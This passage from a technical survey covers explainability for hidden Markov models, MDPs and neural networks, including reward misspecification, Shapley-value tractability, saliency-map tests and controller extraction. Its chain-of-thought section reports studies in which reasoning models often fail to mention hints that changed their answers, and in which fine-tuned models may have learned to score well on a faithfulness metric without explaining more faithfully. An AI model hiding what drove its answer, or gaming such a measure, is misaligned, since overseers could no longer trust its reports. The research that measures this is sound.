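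Koslik, Dupont and colleagues (2025) show in *Flexible unimodal density estimation in hidden Markov models* that a wrong assumption about how long one state lasts can distort the other states too. They simulated two states, one with many very short stays and some long ones, and the other with geometrically distributed stays averaging 10 steps. They fitted an HMM that could give each state's observations a distribution of almost any shape. The model estimated the average stay in the second state at 31.5 steps. Very short visits to the first state are unlikely under the geometric assumption, so the model treated them as odd observations from the second. Requiring each distribution to have a single peak reduced the estimate to 15.4 steps, still above the true average of 10.

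The same thing seems to have happened with 3,114 dives by a narwhal. The flexible model's state for medium-depth dives had a second peak near the surface, so "the whale was diving to medium depth" could describe a dive that barely left the surface. The model also inferred 217 changes of behaviour, compared with 325 when each state had one peak.

A hidden semi-Markov model removes the geometric assumption. As *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) describes it, the process draws a length of stay when it enters a state, remains there for that long, and then moves to a different state. The cost depends on how freely the lengths can vary. The formulas in *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) give these totals for three states:

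| Distribution of stays | Parameters for the hidden process |
|---|---|
| Geometric (ordinary HMM) | 8 |
| Shifted Poisson | 8 |
| Shifted negative binomial | 11 |
| Separate probability for each length up to 30 steps | 92 |

The shifted Poisson adds no parameters, but its shape is also rigid. If the average stay is 10 steps, one-step stays are almost impossible. The last option can fit any pattern of stay lengths up to 30 steps but needs much more data.

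The computation also grows, because the model must track how long each stay has lasted. Adding that time to the state restores the Markov property but turns three states into as many as 90. An explanation then has to cover durations as well as states, for example "the cycle is probably nearly over because it has run for nine minutes".

### Rewards that stand for the wrong aim

McFadden and colleagues mention a network-defence policy that locks every account because its rewards are badly chosen. If the reward counts only intrusions, the explanation "locking the accounts prevents intrusions" is both faithful and true. But the aim it justifies is wrong, because locking every account also leaves nobody able to use the network.

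The sepsis model has a less obvious version of this problem. It gives a reward of 100 if a patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. One patient in the records had advanced lung cancer, and he, his family and his doctors eventually chose comfort care. Ji and colleagues suggest that his doctors may already have been treating him with comfort in mind during the period the model covers. If so, an explanation that a treatment gives the best chance of survival would not address the doctors' goal.

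Splitting the value by type of reward can't reveal an aim that has no reward in the model. Someone who knows the aim has to notice that it is missing, as the students did when the course adviser's recommendations didn't account for their interests.

### A system that has changed

An MDP's transition probabilities are usually fixed, but real systems change. McFadden and colleagues point out that attackers adapt to what defenders do, so a model of last year's attacks can be wrong this year.

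Changes can go unnoticed even without an opponent. Suppose the factory recorded 30 breakdowns in 200 steps of running worn machines, and so estimated the breakdown probability at 0.15. It then fits better bearings, which reduce the true probability to 0.05, so it should now run its worn machines. If it adds new records to the old ones, it will need about 118 more steps of running worn machines before the estimate is likely to fall below 0.113. But the factory will never collect those records if it follows the model's advice to repair every worn machine. The repairs will continue, and the explanation for them will still be based on breakdowns that the new bearings mostly prevent.

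### Ranges instead of single numbers

Each of these errors corresponds to a part of the model that a person can find and change. Uncertain probabilities are the easiest to handle. An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper limit.

With three breakdowns in 20 steps, a standard 95% confidence interval for p is 0.03 to 0.38. Over that range, running the worn machine is worth between 56.0 and 67.0, and repairing it is worth 64.41, so we can't tell from the records which is better.

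Robust value iteration chooses the action that is best under the least favourable probabilities in the intervals. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that the model checkers PRISM and Storm both include this method. For this machine, robust value iteration chooses repair. A faithful explanation would cite the breakdown probability of 0.38 and should state that this is the worst case, because an operator could easily mistake the figure for a forecast.

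Intervals can also cover merged states. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) merge states to make large MDPs easier to solve. They prove that if the merged model uses average probabilities, its values can be higher or lower than the true ones, so they give no guaranteed bound. If it uses intervals that cover every state in the group, the true value always lies between the model's worst-case and best-case values.

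For the two kinds of worn machine, the interval is 0.02 to 0.30. Because the interval contains the threshold, the factory can tell that the single state may leave out something important, but not what it leaves out. The robust policy still repairs every worn machine immediately, which gives a value of 77.12 instead of 81.05.

Other recent work learns the ranges from data. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) checks complex requirements on behaviour over time and derives probabilistic guarantees for intervals learned from samples. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) reports substantially tighter estimates than classical interval methods, though its most precise version is hard to solve. Like the robust counterfactual bounds described earlier, these guarantees assume that the states are right and that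 the system hasn't changed since the data was collected.

### Testing whether history matters

Data can contradict the Markov property. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses a simple check that compares what happens over two steps with what the one-step probabilities imply.

For the factory that ran its worn machines until they broke, the estimate of 0.234 implies that a worn machine survives two more steps with probability 0.766² = 0.586. The true figure is 0.536, because a machine that survives the first step is then certain to be in the more dangerous group. The factory would need several hundred records to distinguish this gap from chance.

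Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed a more general test in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*. One algorithm uses the present state to predict the next state, and another uses it to predict the previous state. If the present state contains everything relevant, their prediction errors should be unrelated.

They applied the test to eight weeks of hourly data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state recorded blood glucose, food and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The test rejected the Markov property for states that covered one, two or three hours, but not for four. The estimated value of the resulting policy rose from −90.82 with a one-hour state to −52.57 with a four-hour state. An explanation based only on the current hour would therefore have left out relevant causes. Four hours isn't a firm answer, because failing to reject the property doesn't prove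 it, and the value with a two-hour state was nearly as high, at −57.53.

Tests of the Markov assumption can also mislead. In *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore (2026) scores how much past observations improve predictions after removing everything a flexible model can predict from the present. Mysore added noise that was increasingly correlated over time to 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm. The score rose as it should in seven combinations but fell in eight, apparently because the flexible model had also learned the noise.

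The score worked when Mysore hid the velocities from an agent that balances a pole, rising from 0 to 0.42. Giving the agent its two previous observations raised its reward from 43 to the maximum of 500. But on data from an untrained agent, the score was only 0.002, so a low score is weak evidence that history doesn't matter.

### Odd explanations as clues

Statistical tests can't detect a badly chosen reward, but a person who reads an explanation sometimes can. Work on reward decomposition and causal explanation found several such errors in simulated agents. The sepsis study is a good example with real data.

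Ji and colleagues used the model to simulate what would happen to patients under its policy, then had the results compared with the medical notes. They chose patients by looking for states where the policy's treatment was far more aggressive than the doctors', and for patients whose predicted outcomes were much better than their real ones.

One was a woman recovering well from heart surgery. The policy restarted large doses of fluids and vasopressors, and in two of the model's five simulations she left intensive care within four hours of receiving them. Doctors would normally wean a patient off vasopressors first. Across all simulations that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% of patients were still on vasopressors at the end, compared with 4.9% in the records. The policy's tendency to give these drugs may explain some of the difference.

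Ji and colleagues traced the strange predictions to an error in how the original study had prepared its data. The study cut off each record after 20 four-hour steps and treated everyone still in hospital as if their stay had ended there. The model therefore learned that critically ill patients might leave at any moment. The four-hour steps may also have contributed, because a patient who received vasopressors early in a step could have stopped needing them by the end. Ji and colleagues did not refit the model without these flaws, so it is unclear how much the policy would have improved.

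This method works only when an error produces something that looks wrong to the reader. "Repair, because it avoids replacement costs" looks reasonable whether the estimate is good or bad. A more useful version would be "Repair, because worn machines break with probability 0.15, based on 20 steps recorded before the new bearings. Below 0.113, running them would be better." The operator could then see that the estimate is old, based on little data and close to the threshold.

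## Feature attribution in Markov models and in deep networks

If a Markov model contains a wrong breakdown probability, someone can find the number and correct it. A deep neural network has no single number for that probability. It computes its output through many layers of simple calculations, using thousands or millions of weights learned in training. Most explanations of networks therefore rely on feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input mattered to the output.

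### How people explain networks

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each region affected the network's output. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular example, uses the activations of an internal layer instead of the pixels and displays the result as a heatmap.

Perturbation methods alter part of the image and run the network again. To explain agents that play Atari games, researchers blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the scores of the actions changed. Saulières reports that they did this for groups of five pixels to save computation, and made separate maps of the effect on the agent's policy and on its estimate of the state's value. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that each map still takes several runs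 of the network. Another method masks a whole object, such as an enemy, and measures the change in the Q-values.

Shapley-based attribution, or SHAP, uses the Shapley formula from earlier to divide credit for an output among the input features. Programs for large networks have to approximate the calculation.

Language models can also explain their answers in words. A reasoning model writes out its steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and users can ask any language model to justify an answer afterwards.

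### What a network leaves people to guess

Suppose a network that receives camera images of the factory's machine chooses to repair it, and the saliency map highlights a crack. The map doesn't show the network's estimates of how many breakdowns to expect, what each would cost, or how likely the machine is to be worn, though an operator might conclude from it that the network predicts a breakdown. In an MDP, the reward function gives the costs, and the expected number of breakdowns can be calculated from the transition probabilities. In a POMDP, the belief state gives the probability that the machine is worn.

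Some networks output part of this information. A network trained to estimate Q-values gives the expected total reward of each action, but Yau and colleagues proved that the events expected to follow an action can't generally be worked out from that total. A policy network may give a 60% probability of choosing to repair the machine, but that isn't the probability that the machine is worn.

Written reasoning can mention all of these things, for example "it will probably break, and a replacement costs 40", but it may not describe the computation behind the answer. In an MDP, the 40 in the explanation is the same number that the planner used.

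### Three versions of the Shapley value

Comparing the cost of explanations requires a method that works for both kinds of model. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, analyse three versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in the unknown features:

- **Baseline:** copy them from one fixed reference input.
- **Interventional:** draw them at random, regardless of the known features.
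- **Conditional:** draw them only from inputs that match the known features.

Suppose an alarm listens to two minutes of sound and gives a score of 1 if the second minute is noisy and 0 if it is quiet. It ignores the first minute. The recordings come from the earlier HMM of a worn bearing, in which half of all minutes are noisy, but a noisy minute follows another with probability 0.756. If both minutes are noisy, the shares are:

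| Version | Score with nothing known | First minute's share | Second minute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (both minutes quiet) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The conditional version assigns credit to a minute that the alarm does not use, because noise in the first minute makes noise in the second more likely. SVERL assigned half the credit for a turn to the distance on a road sign for the same reason.

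### Why averages are easy for an HMM

An HMM is a kind of weighted automaton, a model that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and multiplies by a matrix for each symbol. Its score for a sequence w of length L is:

f(w) = αᵀ A(w₁) A(w₂) … A(w_L) β

Here α and β are fixed vectors for the start and the end. In an HMM, each matrix combines the transition probabilities with the probability of the observed symbol. The calculation is then the forward pass in matrix form, and the score is the probability of the whole recording.

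An interventional Shapley value requires an average over every possible recording, and 90 minutes that are each noisy or quiet give 2^90 recordings. An algorithm can avoid listing them all by adding the "noisy" and "quiet" matrices at each minute and then multiplying the 90 sums. This works for the same reason that ac + ad + bc + bd can be computed as (a + b)(c + d), with one multiplication instead of four. To weight each recording by its probability, the algorithm first combines the automaton's matrices with those of the HMM that generates the inputs.

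The sum over subsets of features works similarly. A subset's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size, which an automaton can count as it reads.

Marzouk and colleagues prove that baseline and interventional values can therefore be computed in polynomial time for weighted automata, even when the inputs follow an HMM, but the computation can still be slow. Multiplying their bounds for the separate steps gives a running time that grows with the ninth power of the recording's length, though they expect better algorithms could reduce this. In a follow-up, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) show that much of this type of calculation can run in parallel.

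A recurrent neural network also reads a sequence step by step, but one with ReLU activations replaces negative numbers with zero at every step. Applying ReLU to a sum doesn't generally give the same result as applying it to each term and then adding, so the shortcut fails.

No other shortcut exists unless P = NP. The proof uses the fact that Shapley values sum to the network's output for the actual input minus its average output. Anyone who could compute the values quickly could also work out the average, and so tell whether the network ever outputs 1 for a sequence of that length. Marzouk and colleagues prove that deciding this is NP-hard for recurrent ReLU networks.

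The table shows their results for inputs that follow an HMM. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton, including an HMM's probability | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Single decision tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Many trees, outputs added up | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
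| Many trees, majority vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid network | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Recurrent ReLU network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

### Where the advantage ends

Computing conditional values for automata is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem. It requires dividing by the probability of the known features, which differs for every subset, so the sum no longer reduces to a single matrix product. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, had already shown that conditional values take polynomial time if the inputs follow an ordinary Markov chain with no hidden states, because a known symbol then makes the symbols before it independent of those after it.

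HMM users therefore have to choose between versions that take little compute but may evaluate the model on recordings that could never occur, and a version that uses only realistic recordings but is intractable in general.

The polynomial result for HMMs also applies only to the probability of a recording, or to the difference between its probabilities under two models. An engineer would normally want to explain a state probability, a likelihood ratio or the Viterbi path, but the theorem doesn't cover these because the first two involve a division and the third involves a maximum.

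Adding a threshold can make the problem hard. In the table, the two rows for groups of trees differ only in whether the model reports the total or a yes-or-no verdict. Something similar happens with an HMM. Recall the parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats, and consider an HMM for parliaments of any size that works like this:

1. It picks a party at random, with probability proportional to its seats.
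2. It writes a 1 in that party's position.
3. It writes 0 or 1 in every other position with equal probability.

The probability of a sequence is then proportional to the total seats of the parties marked 1. An alarm that goes off when this probability reaches a certain limit is therefore deciding whether those parties have a majority. A party's baseline Shapley value, measured against a sequence of zeros, is positive only if its seats can change a result. Deciding that a party's seats can never change a result is coNP-complete, and Marzouk and colleagues use the same voting problem in their proofs about networks. So explaining a thresholded decision can be intractable even for an HMM. (It isn't always, since a single decision tree that outputs a class stays easy.)

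*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* proves that Shapley values are also tractable for some neural networks, including linear recurrent networks. In binarized networks, whose weights and signals are all +1 or −1, they are tractable if the layers have a fixed width, but can be hard to compute with just one hidden layer if that layer is wide. For ordinary networks, they can be intractable even with a single sigmoid neuron. These results concern only how long attributions take to compute. A narrow binarized network with hundreds of layers would have tractable Shapley values, but no one could understand it by reading it.

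### The smallest reason that is enough

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the output, whatever the values of the other features. The earlier policy repairs a machine if its wear is at least 3 and a spare part is in stock. For a machine with wear 4 and no spare part, the decision tree tests the wear, then the stock, and outputs the action "run". The lack of a part is a sufficient reason by itself, because the policy never repairs a machine without one, so the path through the tree includes two conditions where one is enough.

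*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports an earlier proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees. For neural networks it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. A program can quickly check whether a given set of features is sufficient for a tree by looking at the leaves that remain possible, but the same check can be intractable for a network.

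People can accept a reason from which no feature can be removed, even if a different set of features would be smaller. For a tree, a program can find such a reason by removing features one at a time as long as the remaining ones are sufficient. Finding the smallest set is also manageable when the tree is small. A tree with 15 nodes has seven tests, so if each test uses one variable, there are at most 128 sets to try.

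Minimal reasons are harder to find when exceptions are allowed, for example when a reason has to give the same action in only 80% of cases. Adding a true fact to such a reason can lower the percentage. In the example, the policy runs the machine in eight of the ten states but in only one of the two states with wear 4, so learning the wear lowers the figure from 80% to 50%. Dropping features one at a time therefore no longer works reliably, and finding a minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard even for trees.

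Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem becomes easier if the percentage is an average over all inputs. They give polynomial-time methods for decision trees, and for any model, including a network, when the average is over a fixed dataset. The reasons these methods find describe what the model generally relies on, so they can't explain a single decision.

### Do saliency maps match what networks do?

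Researchers used saliency maps for years to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents but did little to test these explanations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims based on such maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some popular interpretations of saliency maps by changing the game's state and redrawing the map. In Breakout, players bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and can score many points by opening a tunnel to the top. An agent's saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. When they moved the tunnel sideways, the brightness didn't reliably move with it.

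In another game, Amidar, the agent's maps highlighted the on-screen score. Changing the score shown made the agent play worse, by amounts that depended on the type of change, but the maps stayed almost the same. Measurements over 1,000 frames also showed no consistent relationship between how close enemies were and how strongly the maps highlighted them, although the maps had seemed to highlight close enemies more. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on the highlighting.

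Despite these results, the maps may still have been right about the pixels. An agent may well respond to a tunnel on the right and not to one on the left. The mistake was in how people interpreted the maps. In an MDP, the named states and rewards would have supplied that interpretation.

Later work has focused on whether the maps highlight the right pixels. In a deletion test, researchers remove the most highlighted regions of an image first and record how quickly the network loses confidence. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a network that classifies breast MRI scans, removing regions in four ways. The table gives the average area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, for two of the best attribution methods and for removing regions in random order.

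| How they removed regions | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with "black" | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Replaced with "white" | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Replaced with the image's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Blocked inside the network | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The maps look barely better than chance when tested with black patches, but much better with blocking, which Poolpol and colleagues consider the soundest method. The scans have no natural "missing" value, so every test requires an artificial one, and a black patch may affect the network's output in ways unrelated to the scan. Baseline Shapley values depend on their reference input in the same way.

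They also found that similar-looking maps could have quite different scores, so a doctor can't judge a map's faithfulness by whether it highlights the lesion. Their network was right only 57% of the time, and it is unclear whether the methods would rank the same on a more accurate network.

Shapley scores have had similar problems inside language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the scores of 116 internal features with the effect of artificially changing each one. The correlation between importance score and effect size was 0.26 or 0.28, depending on the type of classifier. The scores did not significantly predict the direction of the effect. The weights of the simpler, linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

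All these tests are indirect because nobody has an independent account of how the network works. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that an explanation of a network can be "plausible, confident, and wrong with no way to tell". They also argue that simple transparent models don't help with testing, because the explanation of such a model is essentially the model itself. To get a test case that is both complex and fully known, they rebuilt the Atari console in a form that gradient methods can analyse. Their version matches the original emulator exactly on 64 games. So far, they have demonstrated the approach only on the path from the joystick to the screen, and the console is not a learned network.

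The dismissal of simple models seems too strong. Even the trivial two-minute alarm shows that one version of SHAP gives credit to a feature the alarm ignores. If a method fails on a model this small, relying on it for a large one requires a good justification.

### Does written reasoning match what networks do?

Researchers can test a chain of thought by planting something that may influence the model's answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to an answer. For example, some hints gave the user's supposed opinion, and others put the answer in metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint.

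The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rate varied by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, some classifiers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. The percentages can also depend on the type of hint. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

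A high rate doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful, because the test covers only the influence that the researchers planted. Explanations of MDPs can also leave out a decisive factor. Khan's method explained the repair of the worn machine without mentioning breakdowns, although avoiding one was the reason for the repair. But anyone can find that omission by looking at the MDP's rewards, while Young had to run the models 41,832 times to find theirs.

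Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, studied explanations that a model writes after its answer. For more than 85,000 answers from two small Llama models, they estimated how much each word of the question influenced the answer and the explanation. They then compared the ranking of words by influence on the answer with the ranking by influence on the explanation.

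| Attribution method | Average rank correlation, across datasets and models |
|---|---|
| LIME (hides words and fits a simple model to the results) | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Layer Integrated Gradients (adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one) | 0.39 to 0.46 |

Agreement was low by one measure and moderate by the other, and it was about the same for right and wrong answers. So even a convincing explanation of a correct answer may draw on different words from the ones that produced the answer. Admoni and colleagues improved agreement by training the models to prefer better-matched explanations, but the gains on one attribution method didn't carry over to the other. The models may have learned to score well on a particular measure rather than to explain their answers more faithfully.

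### Whether to use a readable model in the first place

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black-box models. She warns that explaining black-box models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm.

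The faithfulness tests support her, because a correlation of 0.28 between an explanation and the real effect is a weak basis for a medical decision. Readability also helped with the sepsis model described earlier, because Ji and colleagues could follow its predictions state by state and find the error in its data.

But a Markov model can be hard to read even when its parts have names, as the course-advising MDP and the largest decision trees for hidden-state problems showed. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that researchers had often assumed, without a formal argument, that automata are more transparent than networks. The results on Shapley values now provide part of that argument, although they concern how hard one type of explanation is to compute.

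Images and language are a bigger obstacle because they don't come with a list of states. Even a complete list may not help. The Atari console's memory, for example, holds 128 bytes, so it has 2^1024 possible contents, or more than 10^308. Nobody could write out a policy for each, and someone still has to work out what the bytes mean in the game, such as which ones hold the position of the ball.

Rudin's advice is therefore most convincing where the important variables are known and a small model performs about as well as a network. A factory that measures wear directly has little reason to use a network to schedule repairs. If it has only a camera, it could use a network to estimate the wear and an MDP to choose the action. People could still inspect the costs and breakdown probabilities, but a faithful explanation of the decision would also have to account for the network's estimate of wear.

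## Finding Markov states inside neural networks

A network that schedules repairs from camera images may have learned something like the "worn" state of an MDP without being given it. Researchers look for such states in two ways. They can convert the network's memory into a state machine and examine it, or they can calculate what an ideal observer would believe after each observation and look for those beliefs in the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input.

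### From a network's memory to a state machine

A recurrent policy network carries a memory vector from one step to the next, and this vector can take infinitely many values. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, reduce it to a finite list of states:

1. Run the trained network and record its memory vectors and the features it extracts from each observation.
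2. Train two autoencoders, one for the memory and one for the features. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here, every number in the compressed version must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the network, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through them. If its score drops, train the new network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run it again and record which state follows each combination of state and observation.
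5. Minimise the machine by merging states that lead to the same actions whatever the network observes next.

The result is a finite-state controller in which each state has one action. On artificial problems where the smallest machine was known, the method found exactly that machine in 11 of 12 tests.

It also produced very small machines for some Atari games. For Pong, about 380 states shrank to three or four, and the machine still got the maximum score of 21. Each observation led to the same state whatever the previous state had been, so this policy didn't need its memory. The machine for Bowling had only one possible observation, so it played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

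Results were worse in other games. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to between 377 and 423. One reason was that a player has to press "fire" to continue after clearing the first board, and the machine never did because the autoencoders had reconstructed this rare situation badly. An extracted machine can therefore describe ordinary play correctly but be wrong about the unusual events that people are more likely to ask about.

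### What the smallest machine hides

Two of the method's inventors later criticised its last step, minimisation. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) shows that this step merges situations that mean different things to a person. One state of the smallest Pong machine covered frames from clearly different moments of play. Minimising a factory's controller would likewise merge "just repaired" with "waiting for a spare part" if the same actions followed both.

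Danesh and colleagues keep the large machine and simplify only its diagram. For example, they replace an unbranched chain of states with a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. They then remove branches one at a time and check whether the score falls.

| Task | States in the full machine | Decision points | Decision points left after removing branches | States in the smallest machine |
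|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 |

A fixed sequence of actions could replace each of the seven Atari policies studied without losing any points. This was possible because the games contained no randomness, so the same actions always had the same results.

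At one decision point in the full Pong machine, the policy chose a branch based on a tiny difference in the ball's position that alternated between odd and even rounds. Every branch led to equally good play. A saliency map would have highlighted the ball, and a viewer would probably have concluded that the agent was tracking it in order to hit it. The ball's position determined the branch, but the agent didn't need that information to win.

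Removing branches changes the policy, so this test shows what the agent needs but not what it responds to. An explanation of why the original agent took a particular branch should still mention the ball.

For CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the result was easy to understand. The policy pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. For Lunar Lander, almost all the decision points remained, and Danesh and colleagues could explain only some of them. When they added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes produced mostly different states, so there was no compact machine to interpret.

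### Grouping states by their features

An abstract policy graph describes each group of states by named features. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) build one from a policy, its estimated state values and a record of transitions. They first group the states by action. Within each group, they measure how much the average value differs between states with and without a given yes-or-no feature. They split the group with the largest difference and repeat until every difference is small. Finally, they draw arrows between the groups and label each arrow with the observed transition probability.

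The graph is a Markov chain, so a reader can follow it to see what the agent will probably do next. In an invented manufacturing problem, one group contained all the states with items 2 and 3 in stock, where the agent always made item 1. The graphs stayed small as the problem grew from 32 states to more than a billion. With records from only 10% of the states, the method was over 93% accurate at identifying which features mattered in a state.

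Its predictions of later actions became less accurate with each step if the problem involved chance. Averaging the transitions in a group can destroy the Markov property, just as merging two kinds of worn machine did. Grouping by value can also combine states that have the same action and value but lead to different events, as in the fork where both branches end in a reward of 2.

The method should work for neural networks because it needs only their actions and value estimates. However, Topin and Veloso tested it on policies from value iteration, so their results don't show how well it summarises a network.

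### Small controllers for hidden-state problems

For POMDPs, extraction is useful for evaluation as well as explanation. Users can compute the value of a finite-state controller exactly, but they can normally only estimate a recurrent network's value by running simulations. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent network on a simulated POMDP, extract a controller and check it in the original model.

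They compare two ways to extract it. The first merges histories after which the network acted in statistically similar ways. The second trains another network to imitate the original, but limits it to a chosen number of memory states. In the table, higher values are better, and the last two rows are probabilities of success.

| Problem | States in the POMDP | Network's estimated value | Merged histories: value (memory states) | Imitation: value (memory states) |
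|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| Network | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 (3) |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

The imitation method loses little value with only three memory states, but its controllers aren't necessarily readable. Another benchmark has about 158,000 possible observations, so a table for three memory states could have 474,000 rows. Turning the tables into decision trees, as described earlier, shortens them, but perhaps not enough. The controller and the network may also make different decisions even when their values are similar.

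The losses were larger when one controller had to work for a whole family of POMDPs. In one such case, Hudák and colleagues let the imitating network use continuous memory, and it matched the original. The loss therefore came from restricting the memory to a few states.

### A fractal predicted in advance

The states of an extracted machine have no labels. To avoid this problem, researchers can train a network on data from an HMM they wrote themselves. They then know what each hidden state means and can calculate what an ideal observer would believe after any sequence.

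Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used an HMM with three hidden states, which we can call A, B and C. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and changes to each of the others with probability 0.05. The HMM then emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075. An ideal observer's beliefs would be:

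| Letters so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about A, B or C. A new letter moves every point towards that letter's corner and squeezes the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy. Repeating this for every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller versions of itself. The fractal depends only on the HMM, so the researchers could draw it without looking at a network.

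They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next letter. It received only the letters, not the hidden states. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. In this network the vector had 64 numbers.

The researchers then fitted one affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant) from these 64 numbers to the three probabilities. The map has 195 adjustable numbers, while there are about 88,600 possible sequences of up to ten letters. Fitting it amounts to choosing an angle from which to view the activations, and from that angle they formed the predicted fractal.

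A flexible enough fit can find patterns that aren't there, so the team ran three controls:

- They repeated the fit at earlier points in training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error fell as the network learned.
- They fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. The error was similar.
- They shuffled the beliefs, so that each sequence had the wrong one. The fit then put every point near the centre of the triangle.

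These controls don't rule out that the network represented only the probabilities of the next letter, since in this HMM those probabilities are enough to work out the belief. The researchers therefore trained another transformer on a process that repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

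Those beliefs looked different in the network's activations, so it stored more than next-bit predictions. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the beliefs decoded from the activations, while differences in next-bit predictions explained 31%. But the fit recovered the beliefs only when it used all the layers together.

### How attention can approximate a belief

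An ideal observer updates its belief one letter at a time. A transformer's attention step works differently, because it reads all the earlier letters at once and adds up a weighted contribution from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how attention could get closest to the right belief. It would start from the long-run probabilities π and add a separate correction for each letter:

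π + Σ [P(state now | letter at step s) − π]

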